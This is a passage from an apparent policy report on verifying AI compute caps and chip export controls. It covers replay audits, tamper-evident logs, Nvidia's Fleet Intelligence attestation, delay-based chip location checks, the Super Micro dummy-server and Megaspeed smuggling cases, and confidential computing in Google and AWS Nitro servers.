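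Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on Counterstrike, a multiplayer shooting game. They downloaded 26 cheats from internet forums and found that players had to install every one inside the virtual machine, so a replay on a clean copy would expose them all. They ran four in real games, and the audits caught the cheater each time and cleared the honest players.

The overhead was acceptable for a game. The frame rate fell by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames per second, and the network delay rose to about 5 milliseconds. The compressed log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour. Auditing a 37-minute log took about 34 minutes, because a replay repeats the whole computation.

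The audit is less reliable against a cheat designed to avoid it. It would catch at least four of the 26 cheats (not necessarily the four in the test) however they were built. One example is unlimited ammunition, since the correct program never lets a player fire more rounds than he has. But a program that aims for the player could run outside the virtual machine and send it fake mouse movements. The log would contain those movements as ordinary input, and the replay would match. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest keyboards and mice that sign their signals, which would stop software from faking them. They also imagine a camera watching the screen and a robot arm typing on the keyboard, and a signing keyboard would presumably sign the robot's key presses too.

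The method doesn't carry over easily to a large training run. The prototype could replay only one processor core, and fully replaying the firm's 71-day run would take about as long on a similar cluster. Alice can save time by replaying only some segments of the log, starting from saved snapshots. But a change in a segment she skips can permanently alter the program's state, even if later segments look normal. Researchers have since proposed re-running samples of AI training from committed records, an approach that faces the same trade-off. A replay also covers only what ran inside the audited virtual machine, so it would not reveal the firm's unlogged nodes.

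### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if it contains every event it is supposed to record. Commitments held by outsiders protect the integrity of everything written before the commitment, but they don't show that the log is complete or that its entries were true when written. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* notes that "Lies can also be recorded in logs."

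In the earlier example, an altered scheduler recorded 1.0 million GPU-hours of the forbidden run as customer service. If the firm had sent a signed root to 15 independent witnesses every hour, they would have signed roots of a log that already contained the false labels, and every proof would have passed verification throughout the 90 days. Crosby and Wallach's design doesn't prevent this, because it relies on whoever submits an event to describe it correctly at that moment, and on the firm's cluster the operator both submits the events and keeps the log.

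Hourly commitments would still make the lie harder to maintain. The firm could no longer wait for an investigation and then adjust its records to fit the invoices and witness statements the regulator already has. It would have to choose its story while the jobs are running, before it knows what evidence will turn up. If it assigned the hours to a customer whose systems turned out to have been offline that week, it couldn't switch to another customer. A lying firm would make more mistakes, so logs without any would be better evidence of honesty.

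Certificate Transparency's plan for making its logs more complete is to have browsers reject any certificate that isn't in a log, so that an unlogged certificate is useless to whoever issued it. AI models have no equivalent, since a model trained on unlogged servers works as well as any other. A law could require cloud companies to reject models without a logged training history. That might deter a firm that wants to sell its model through those companies, but not one that uses the model internally or is willing to invent a history.

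Another option is to compare the log with someone else's records of the same events. In Haeberlen and colleagues' system, Bob can't invent a message from Alice because he can't forge her signature, and he can't claim that her message never arrived if he has acknowledged it. As Transparency.dev points out, Certificate Transparency also depends on people who know the facts independently, because only the owner of a web address can tell whether a certificate for it is genuine.

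Under a compute cap, customers could sign receipts for the computing they received. The firm in the example declared that it supplied customers with 2.8 million GPU-hours but supplied only 1.8 million, so its receipts would fall 1.0 million short. Receipts work best when customers rent whole servers, because both sides then count in GPU-hours. Customers of a chatbot can confirm only how many requests they sent, and converting requests into GPU-hours is imprecise. The regulator also has to check that the customers are independent, since the firm could set up a shell company to sign false receipts.

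A secret internal training run has no customer who could contradict the log, so the regulator has to fall back on compute accounting. The declared cluster could supply 8.8 million GPU-hours over the 90 days, and customers confirm 1.8 million, which leaves 7.0 million for a research account capped at 6 million. The firm would have to explain the 1 million GPU-hours above the cap, perhaps by showing that many of its GPUs were idle.

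## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent on the customer's servers

Compute accounting works only if the regulator has a complete list of the firm's chips, and so far that list has come from the firm. The chipmaker could help compile a better one. Nvidia offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which reports the GPUs in a data center to servers that Nvidia runs. The customer installs the software on its own machines and keeps root access to them.

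US officials care about the tool because of export controls, not compute caps. They want to know, for example, whether chips that went to a company in Malaysia are still there. The governed party is then the company that bought the chips, which is usually also the operator.

### From optional tool to requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring power use, temperature and errors across a fleet of GPUs. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to join. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

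Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence less optional in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report, reports that cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, a day before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

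Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Nvidia's leverage is probably greatest before a sale, because a company that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to cooperate. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia who said he would gladly install the tool if promising to do so helped his customers get GPUs approved.

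Nvidia says the tool currently covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The hypothetical firm that could carry out a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days owned 100,000 GPUs by itself.

### What the agent sends and who signs it

The agent is a small open-source program that runs on each server. It can read the server's settings but not change them. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* shows that an administrator needs root access to install it and can remove it with a single command. A token links the agent to the customer's account, and the server appears in an online dashboard within about five minutes.

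The agent mostly sends telemetry, such as power draw, temperature and how busy each GPU is. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the readings pass from the GPU through its driver and two layers of Nvidia's management software to the agent, which can send them to a remote service or write them to a local file. The driver, management software and agent all run on the operator's machine, so someone with root can replace the driver or modify the agent to make a GPU under full load appear idle. The agent is read-only, which assures customers that Nvidia can't interfere with their servers but doesn't prevent this tampering.

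The tool also has an integrity check, which is much harder to fake. As Nvidia (2026) explained when it launched the service, the check uses technology from its work on confidential computing. It works as follows:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its current configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key stored on the device. A chain of certificates connects this key to Nvidia.
3. The agent forwards the signed measurements to a verification service that Nvidia runs.
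4. The service compares them with reference values, which Nvidia produces when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily or on demand. The operator's software passes along the signed measurements. It can withhold them, but it can't alter them without invalidating the signature. A pass is therefore good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware produced the measurements. It doesn't show what job the GPU is running, since a GPU with approved firmware can train a forbidden model as well as a permitted one.

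Fleet Intelligence supports this check only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, it provides only telemetry, so the firm in the earlier example could forge all the data a regulator received from the tool about its 4,096 H100s. The firm could sell half of them and run a program that imitates the agent and still reports 4,096 healthy GPUs. With Blackwell chips, the firm would need a signed response from each one.

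Customers can also download an inventory report signed by Nvidia and give it to an auditor. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that a valid signature proves Fleet Intelligence produced the file and nobody has altered it since, so a customer can't edit it undetected before handing it over. But as with tamper-evident logs, a false reading from an H100 server still gets a valid signature, because Nvidia signs whatever its service received.

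The customer also chooses what goes into the report, and can filter it by location, group of servers or date. An auditor should insist on a report that covers the whole fleet. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* describes two columns that may be the most useful, the dates when each server joined and left the service. If an operator removed 128 servers shortly before an audit, 128 dated entries would remain on a computer the operator doesn't control. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but customers can change that period, so the auditor should ask about that setting too.

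### Locating a chip by delay

On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The integrity check alone would not reveal such a move. A genuine GPU can sign its measurements in either country, and a computer in Malaysia can forward them so that they seem to come from there. Satellite positioning helps little because the signals are too weak inside a data center and easy to fake.

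Timing the answer is a better test. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the GPU a challenge, the GPU returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which limits how far away the GPU can be:

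maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal can travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a GPU that replies within that time is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, a GPU in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, could reply in 3 milliseconds, but one in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shanghai, no matter how many computers in Malaysia help to forward it. A cautious verifier might allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second. That raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Shanghai.

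The operator can add delay by holding back a reply but can't remove delay, so it can make a GPU appear farther away than it is but not closer. Indirect cable routes and busy network equipment also add delay. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the GPU is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the connection is bad.

It is harder to verify which side of a border a server is on. The Chinese city of Nanning is only about 320 kilometres from Hanoi, so a landmark server in Hanoi would need to receive a reply within about 3 milliseconds to rule out Nanning. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost could be lower, since a demonstration with H100s used ordinary servers from Google's cloud. The demonstration also suggests that H100s can sign such replies,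 in which case the lack of attestation for Hopper is a limitation of Fleet Intelligence more than of the chip.

The method depends on several assumptions about the key and the chip that replies:

- The signing key never leaves the GPU. If someone extracts it, a computer in Malaysia can answer for a GPU in Shanghai.
- Every challenge is new and unpredictable. Otherwise the computer in Malaysia can store old signed replies and send them again.
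- The verifier knows the shortest time in which the GPU can sign. Part of the delay is signing time, and the verifier may want to subtract it. If it subtracts 30 milliseconds and the operator can get the GPU to sign in 5, the GPU may be 2,500 kilometres farther away than the calculation allows.
- The operator doesn't run the landmark servers or know how to move them unnoticed.

Even then, the result holds only for the moment of the reply. A GPU that replies from Malaysia on Monday can be moved to another country on Tuesday, so the verifier has to repeat the test.

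### What "location" means in the deployed tool

In December 2025, PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that Nvidia had only demonstrated the software privately and had not formally confirmed that it could locate a chip. It is unclear whether Fleet Intelligence uses this method.

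Nvidia's later documentation describes a simpler design. The listed components of the agent version that Nvidia (2026) released in April include attestation, enrolment and data export, but nothing for location or network delay. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that customers sort their servers into "Compute Zones", which can stand for data centers, states or countries. A new server is "Unassigned" until the customer picks a zone, so an auditor who sees "Kuala Lumpur" listed as a server's zone is seeing a label the customer chose.

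Nvidia might measure delay from its own side or add the feature before the requirement takes effect. But timing ordinary network traffic would locate only the computer that answers, which could be a relay, so the GPU itself would have to sign the timed reply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the November announcement did not specify how location checks would work during audits. Until Nvidia publishes a method, a regulator has little reason to treat the location as more than the customer's declaration.

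### Who does the verifying

Press accounts disagree about whether Nvidia itself sees where the chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the requirement lets Nvidia verify locations, and Jacobs wrote that with the first version, Nvidia could see if its chips appeared in forbidden regions. But Korea JoongAng Daily quotes a TechCrunch report that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia".

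Nvidia says in a statement that customers use Fleet Intelligence to show which products they have, and where, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) audits them. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The customer therefore produces the evidence and the government examines it. Nvidia doesn't claim to track its customers' chips through the tool.

The data nevertheless goes to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, so TechCrunch's wording is wrong if it means that nothing reaches Nvidia's computers. The most likely reading is that Nvidia stores each customer's records but has not committed to searching them for signs of smuggling. Storage alone has some value, because root access on the customer's machines isn't enough to rewrite a record once it is on Nvidia's servers. But a discrepancy may go unnoticed until an audit, and Nvidia isn't neutral, since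 it makes money selling chips to the companies under audit.

### GPUs, jobs and customers outside its view

The Fleet Intelligence dashboard shows only servers that the customer has enrolled, so, like the scheduler, it misses any that the customer leaves out. The firm that owned 5,120 GPUs could enrol just the 4,096 it admitted to.

A regulator could close much of this gap by comparing the signed answers with Nvidia's sales records. If the GPUs were Blackwells, the comparison would show 1,024 that were sold but sent no signed answer. Some might be broken, in storage or legitimately resold, but the firm would have to account for them. This comparison would probably be the tool's most valuable contribution to a compute cap, because it tests the one claim that Slurm's records can't. It works only if the regulator gets the sales records from Nvidia and its resellers, not from the firm.

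The number of GPUs gives the regulator an upper limit on the computing the firm could have done with them. The count doesn't show what the firm did, since even unfalsified telemetry records only how hard each GPU is working. On a rented machine, the tool also can't show who the customer is. A Chinese company can use a GPU in Malaysia without moving it. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses that practice separately.

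### Kill switches and mandatory checks

Finding a GPU in the wrong country doesn't stop it from working, so some US policymakers have suggested a kill switch, a feature for disabling exported chips remotely. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia's main argument is that hackers could use such features too.

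That is a serious argument against remote shutdown, since anyone who stole the means to trigger it might be able to disable data centers in many countries at once. Nvidia also has a commercial motive. Chinese authorities had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in one of its chips, and foreign customers may avoid hardware that the US government can switch off. But the security argument applies much less to location checks because, as Transformer notes, timing a signed reply requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

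Supporters of mandatory checks argue that smugglers won't volunteer for them. BIS has few resources for following chips through chains of resellers, and remote checks could help it decide which sites to visit. Industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association objected in July 2025 that tracking requirements were "burdensome" and called for a review of their technical feasibility first. Other critics fear that surveillance features would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

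The two sides also disagree about how long it would take to add location checks. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, originally allowed 180 days, but major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replies that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, and IAPS thinks six months might be enough. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that monitoring is impractical, but it doesn't settle whether reliable location checks are practical, because Nvidia hasn't shown that its tool performs them.

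Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

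The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. If the department accepts as inventory monitoring an agent that customers install and label with locations they choose, a smuggler can comply too. If it instead requires timed replies that the GPU signs and an outsider measures, a smuggler can't make a distant GPU pass and has to leave it out of the test. BIS would then have a list of GPUs that had stopped replying, and could send an inspector to look for them.

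## The dummy-server indictment and the Megaspeed chip count

An inspector who goes looking for missing servers also has to establish that the ones she finds are real. On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors made public an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, alleges that the scheme worked like this:

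1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The manufacturer delivered the servers to Company-1, usually through Taiwan.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, without the licence that US law requires.
4. The defendants and Company-1 produced false documents showing Company-1 as the end user.
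5. When inspectors were due, the conspirators filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which looked like the real ones but didn't work.

The manufacturer's auditors came first, in August 2025. The conspirators then allegedly reused some of the same dummies for a US Commerce Department inspection. Beforehand, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this.

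Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 seemed to have enough data-center space for everything it bought. If this is true, senior people at the manufacturer helped the customer it was inspecting, and even an honest compliance team is of limited use as a verifier if a board member can overrule it.

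### Purchases, diversion and a guilty plea

According to prosecutors, Company-1 bought roughly $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often give this purchase total as the value of the smuggled servers. The prosecutors' figure for diverted servers is at least about $510 million, and it covers only late April to mid-May 2025. Their release gives no overall total for diversion, although its heading refers to a conspiracy to divert "billions". On these figures, the total could be anywhere from about $510 million to $2.5 billion.

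The number of servers is also unclear. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Washington version of the Department of Justice's release, alleges thousands of dummy servers, but in the same release an FBI official refers to hundreds of diverted servers.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun has a plea agreement, but prosecutors haven't disclosed whether he will cooperate.

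Sun's plea admits that he took part in the conspiracies, but it doesn't establish every detail in the indictment or prove anything against Liaw. The use of dummy servers is still legally an allegation, though prosecutors support it with photographs and camera footage. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the company was deceived.

### Counting Megaspeed's GPUs

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia-based computing in Southeast Asia, is about whether anyone has ever seen most of its chips. According to MEXC, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were from the Blackwell generation. When Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers, they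 saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs.

There may be an innocent explanation, such as late construction or chips held in storage or moved to another site. But most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, and a company whose business is renting out chips has a strong reason to install them.

Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* relays a Reuters report of a larger sum in Megaspeed's internal records. The $13.3 billion can't be added to the imports or treated as a count of chips, because the records include orders, deposits and loans, and they don't show that hardware went to China.

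Tom's Hardware reported that Bloomberg also found a gap between Megaspeed's imports and its declared data-center capacity. Later news about two of Megaspeed's landlords allows a similar rough comparison. Bridge Data Centres, which had reserved 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed in Malaysia, gave that space to another company in early 2026, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*. DayOne, which rented 18 megawatts to a Megaspeed unit, is also ending its contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. The two amounts total 86.4 megawatts, but the 136,000 GPUs would need about 95 megawatts before cooling, even if each drew only the 700 watts of an H100.

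Megaspeed had projects at other sites, so this doesn't prove that chips are missing, but an inspector could ask where the rest were plugged in. Bridge's decision also left it unclear where the Nvidia servers seen in its buildings the previous autumn had gone. Nvidia declined to say whether it had visited Megaspeed's sites in recent months. Hindustan Times also reports that Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026, at US request, and found unused racks but no Nvidia GPUs.

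Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. It says that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected it within six months and found no evidence of a violation, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. Those inspections count in its favour, but inspectors can find no violation without accounting for every chip. How much weight the inspections deserve depends on how many of the 136,000 GPUs the inspectors saw, who chose the machines, and whether anybody switched them on.

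### A rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* summarises the findings. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed and is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The Chinese firm Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The loan filing included the rack's serial number. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had made the rack.

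Gigabyte at first declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the GB300 NVL72 rack in Shanghai. It later traced the rack to Malaysia and described it as a licensed sample shipped in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how the rack got from Malaysia to China.

The link to Megaspeed is suggestive but weak. Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed and describes the relationship as ordinary business. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the hardware. One rack of 72 GPUs accounts for almost none of the gap between what Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia's visitors saw. But the filings cover only equipment pledged as loan collateral, so they can't show how much other equipment is in the building.

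### What Nvidia knew

In November 2025, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators returned to that statement when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

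Huang (2026) was more cautious in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He "did not believe" that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and said Nvidia would continue to investigate. He mentioned Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling but said no company could stop smuggling alone. In answer to questions, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, and blamed companies several sales removed from Nvidia's own customers.

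Huang testified about a visit to a Megaspeed data center where some employees hadn't wanted Nvidia's staff to examine their systems. Nvidia's general counsel responded by putting Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates the listing to June 2025, five months before the "no diversion" interview. Huang said he learned of it only later and couldn't recall when.

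Huang may have believed what he told Bloomberg, but Nvidia had already met resistance to an inspection and thought it serious enough to stop selling to Megaspeed, a very large customer. His claim of "no diversion" could therefore mean at most that Nvidia had found none in what Megaspeed let it see.

The ban apparently had gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the ban. Some of those chips may already have been on order. Nvidia also sells most of its data-center GPUs through distributors and other intermediaries, so its "no sell" list doesn't directly control every sale.

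### Records made for someone else

The Justice Department doesn't explain in its releases what first led investigators to the Super Micro defendants. It does mention warehouse video and encrypted messages about order sizes, destinations in China and ways to hide the scheme. Orders that grew too fast had already alerted the compliance team. In Megaspeed's case, most of the evidence came from customs records, landlords' communications with their lenders, and loan filings.

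These records are valuable in large part because people made most of them for purposes other than export control. Shuoyao's lender needed to know which rack it could seize if the loan went bad, so the borrower had a reason to give the right serial number. Company-1's leases, by contrast, were allegedly false. An auditor who relies on the tenant's word about a lease can be misled, but asking the landlord gives her a second party who could contradict the tenant.

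Shipping records are easier to falsify, because the sender describes the goods. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 3% of what prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted in a few weeks. Such records probably reveal careless smugglers more often than large ones.

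### Better inspections

A serial number helped reporters identify the rack in Shanghai, but an inspector who checks only the label is easy to fool. Smugglers had already copied serial numbers from real servers onto other equipment to get past spot checks in 2024, and some had changed the number stored in a server's operating system, according to Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*, which relays a report by The Information. Looking up the number in the manufacturer's database confirms that a server with that number exists, but not that it is the one being inspected.

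A stronger test is to switch the machine on and have its GPUs sign a fresh challenge with their built-in keys. A replica without working chips can't do that. Each GPU has its own key, so the operator also can't pass off one real server as two, provided the inspector checks both at the same time. Otherwise staff could drive the same servers from one warehouse to the next.

The inspector needn't test every machine. If 200 of a warehouse's 1,000 servers are dummies and she switches on 20 at random, the chance that all 20 work is about 1%. If only ten are dummies, she would miss them all about 82% of the time. Random testing is therefore likely to detect fraud on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case, but unlikely to reveal that a few machines are missing.

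Unannounced inspections would also help, because it takes time to move stickers with a hair dryer and bring in thousands of dummy servers. But a company that keeps its dummies from one inspection to the next, as Company-1 allegedly did, needs less warning the second time, so surprise works best together with random testing.

### A complete inventory

None of these tests finds a server in a building the inspector doesn't know about. The manufacturers' sales records help, but the verifier also has to follow each chip through every later sale.

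A server missing from one company's warehouse may be running as an unlogged node in another's data center. If a front company had bought the imaginary firm's 1,024 hidden H100s, a regulator who inspected only the firm would never learn of them. She might find them by asking the front company to produce its servers. A complete inventory is therefore expensive, because it has to cover buyers whom the compute cap doesn't restrict and who have no other reason to let an inspector in.

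Hiding 1,024 GPUs would be a small operation compared with the one in the indictment. Megaspeed's imports cost about $34,000 per GPU on average, so servers with 1,024 GPUs would cost roughly $35 million. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants diverted $510 million worth of servers, nearly 15 times as much, in under a month. At Megaspeed's average price, that would buy about 15,000 GPUs. If these were all H100s in one cluster, running as efficiently as in the earlier example, they could reach 10^25 operations in about 20 days. The real servers contained a mix of chips and may have gone to many buyers, so this estimate indicates only the scale.

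Both cases concern hardware that crossed borders, or may have crossed them, in breach of export controls. Neither shows that anyone has altered a scheduler to get around a compute cap. The Super Micro case is relevant because people with billions of dollars in sales at stake allegedly staged physical evidence for professional auditors and a government officer, which is far more work than editing a log. Even if Company-1 had run flawless, tamper-proof quota software on every server it still had, that software would not have limited the servers in China.

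## Confidential computing and clouds that shut out their own administrators

Some cloud companies run servers that their own administrators can't log in to. They built these servers to reassure customers that their data is private. An ordinary Slurm cluster has no such protection against its administrator. If hardware can keep an administrator out of a customer's files, it might also keep her from lifting a compute cap.

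### How a server proves what it has loaded

The method is attestation, which rests on a signing key, locked in a security chip, that even root can't read. Google uses such chips to check the servers in its own data centers. According to Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, a check works roughly like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer certifies the key, so that a verifier can tell a genuine chip from an imitation.
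2. When the server starts, the chip records a fingerprint of the first piece of replaceable code before that code runs. The same happens with each later piece.
3. A verifier on another computer sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs this number together with the recorded fingerprints.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
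6. If they match, the verifier releases something the server needs, such as a job, a password or a decryption key.

As in the location tests, the random number prevents the use of stored replies. An administrator with root can still install a patched scheduler, but the patch changes the fingerprint, and the chip records the new fingerprint before the patched code can interfere. The password to the management controller doesn't help her either, because in Google's design the controller carries messages between the verifier and the chip but can't forge them.

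The chip reports what the server loaded, so the approved software has to refuse any code that someone tries to add later. The check also depends on who wrote the list of approved software. Google's scheduler checks each server just before giving it work, and a server that fails gets no customer jobs and none of the short-lived credentials that jobs need to reach other services. This protects well against an intruder who has replaced the firmware on one machine, but it doesn't restrict Google, whose control plane generates and signs the list for every server.

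The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025) warns that customers may not be fully protected against a cloud company that runs the verifier and acts maliciously. It suggests using a separate verifier, splitting the job among several parties, or continuously auditing the company's verifier. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview*, customers can check an Nvidia GPU's fingerprints themselves, but still against values that Nvidia supplies. A regulator enforcing a compute cap would have to write the list of accepted values and run the check herself, or appoint someone neutral to do so.

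Confidential computing combines these checks with a processor that encrypts a program's memory so that the hypervisor and the administrator can't read it. Intel sells two versions, SGX for selected parts of a program and TDX for a whole virtual machine, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* explains. A hospital could rent a server, ask for a signed report on the software inside the protected memory, and send the key to its patient records only if it recognised the software's fingerprint.

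### AWS Nitro

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, took a different approach with its Nitro system, launched in 2017. AWS moved most of the work of running virtual machines, including storage and networking, from the main processor to separate cards of its own design. A small hypervisor does the remaining work, and a security chip protects the server's firmware. While the server starts, a controller checks the system software. If the controller detects a change, the keys for the next stage of startup stay locked and the server goes out of service, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*.

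Nobody can log in to AWS's Nitro servers. AWS says that even staff with the highest privileges can do maintenance only through a limited set of commands, which the system authenticates and logs. None of these commands gives access to customer data. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that there is "no equivalent of a 'root' user". The design makes repairs harder, because AWS engineers can't examine a rare fault on the server itself and have to reproduce it on separate test hardware with the customer's help.

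In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review seven claims about Nitro, including that it has no login, that it logs every administrative command, and that servers run only signed software. NCC's report, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), concluded that the design fully supports all seven.

NCC Group reached this conclusion mostly by interviewing senior Nitro engineers and reading AWS's design documents. It did no hands-on testing and didn't review in detail how AWS had built particular components. The review excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security, and NCC Group doesn't vouch that what AWS told it was accurate or that the installed system matches the design. The review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed Nitro without an administrator login, but much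 weaker evidence of what any one server is running.

Redford and Kuan also rely on incentives, writing that AWS staff have no reason to read customers' data and that such access would go against the company's business goals. This is plausible for privacy, but it wouldn't apply to a law capping the training of Amazon's own models, because the company might gain from an exception. Nitro stops an employee from putting code directly on a server, but management could still approve, sign and distribute a new version of the hypervisor through the normal process.

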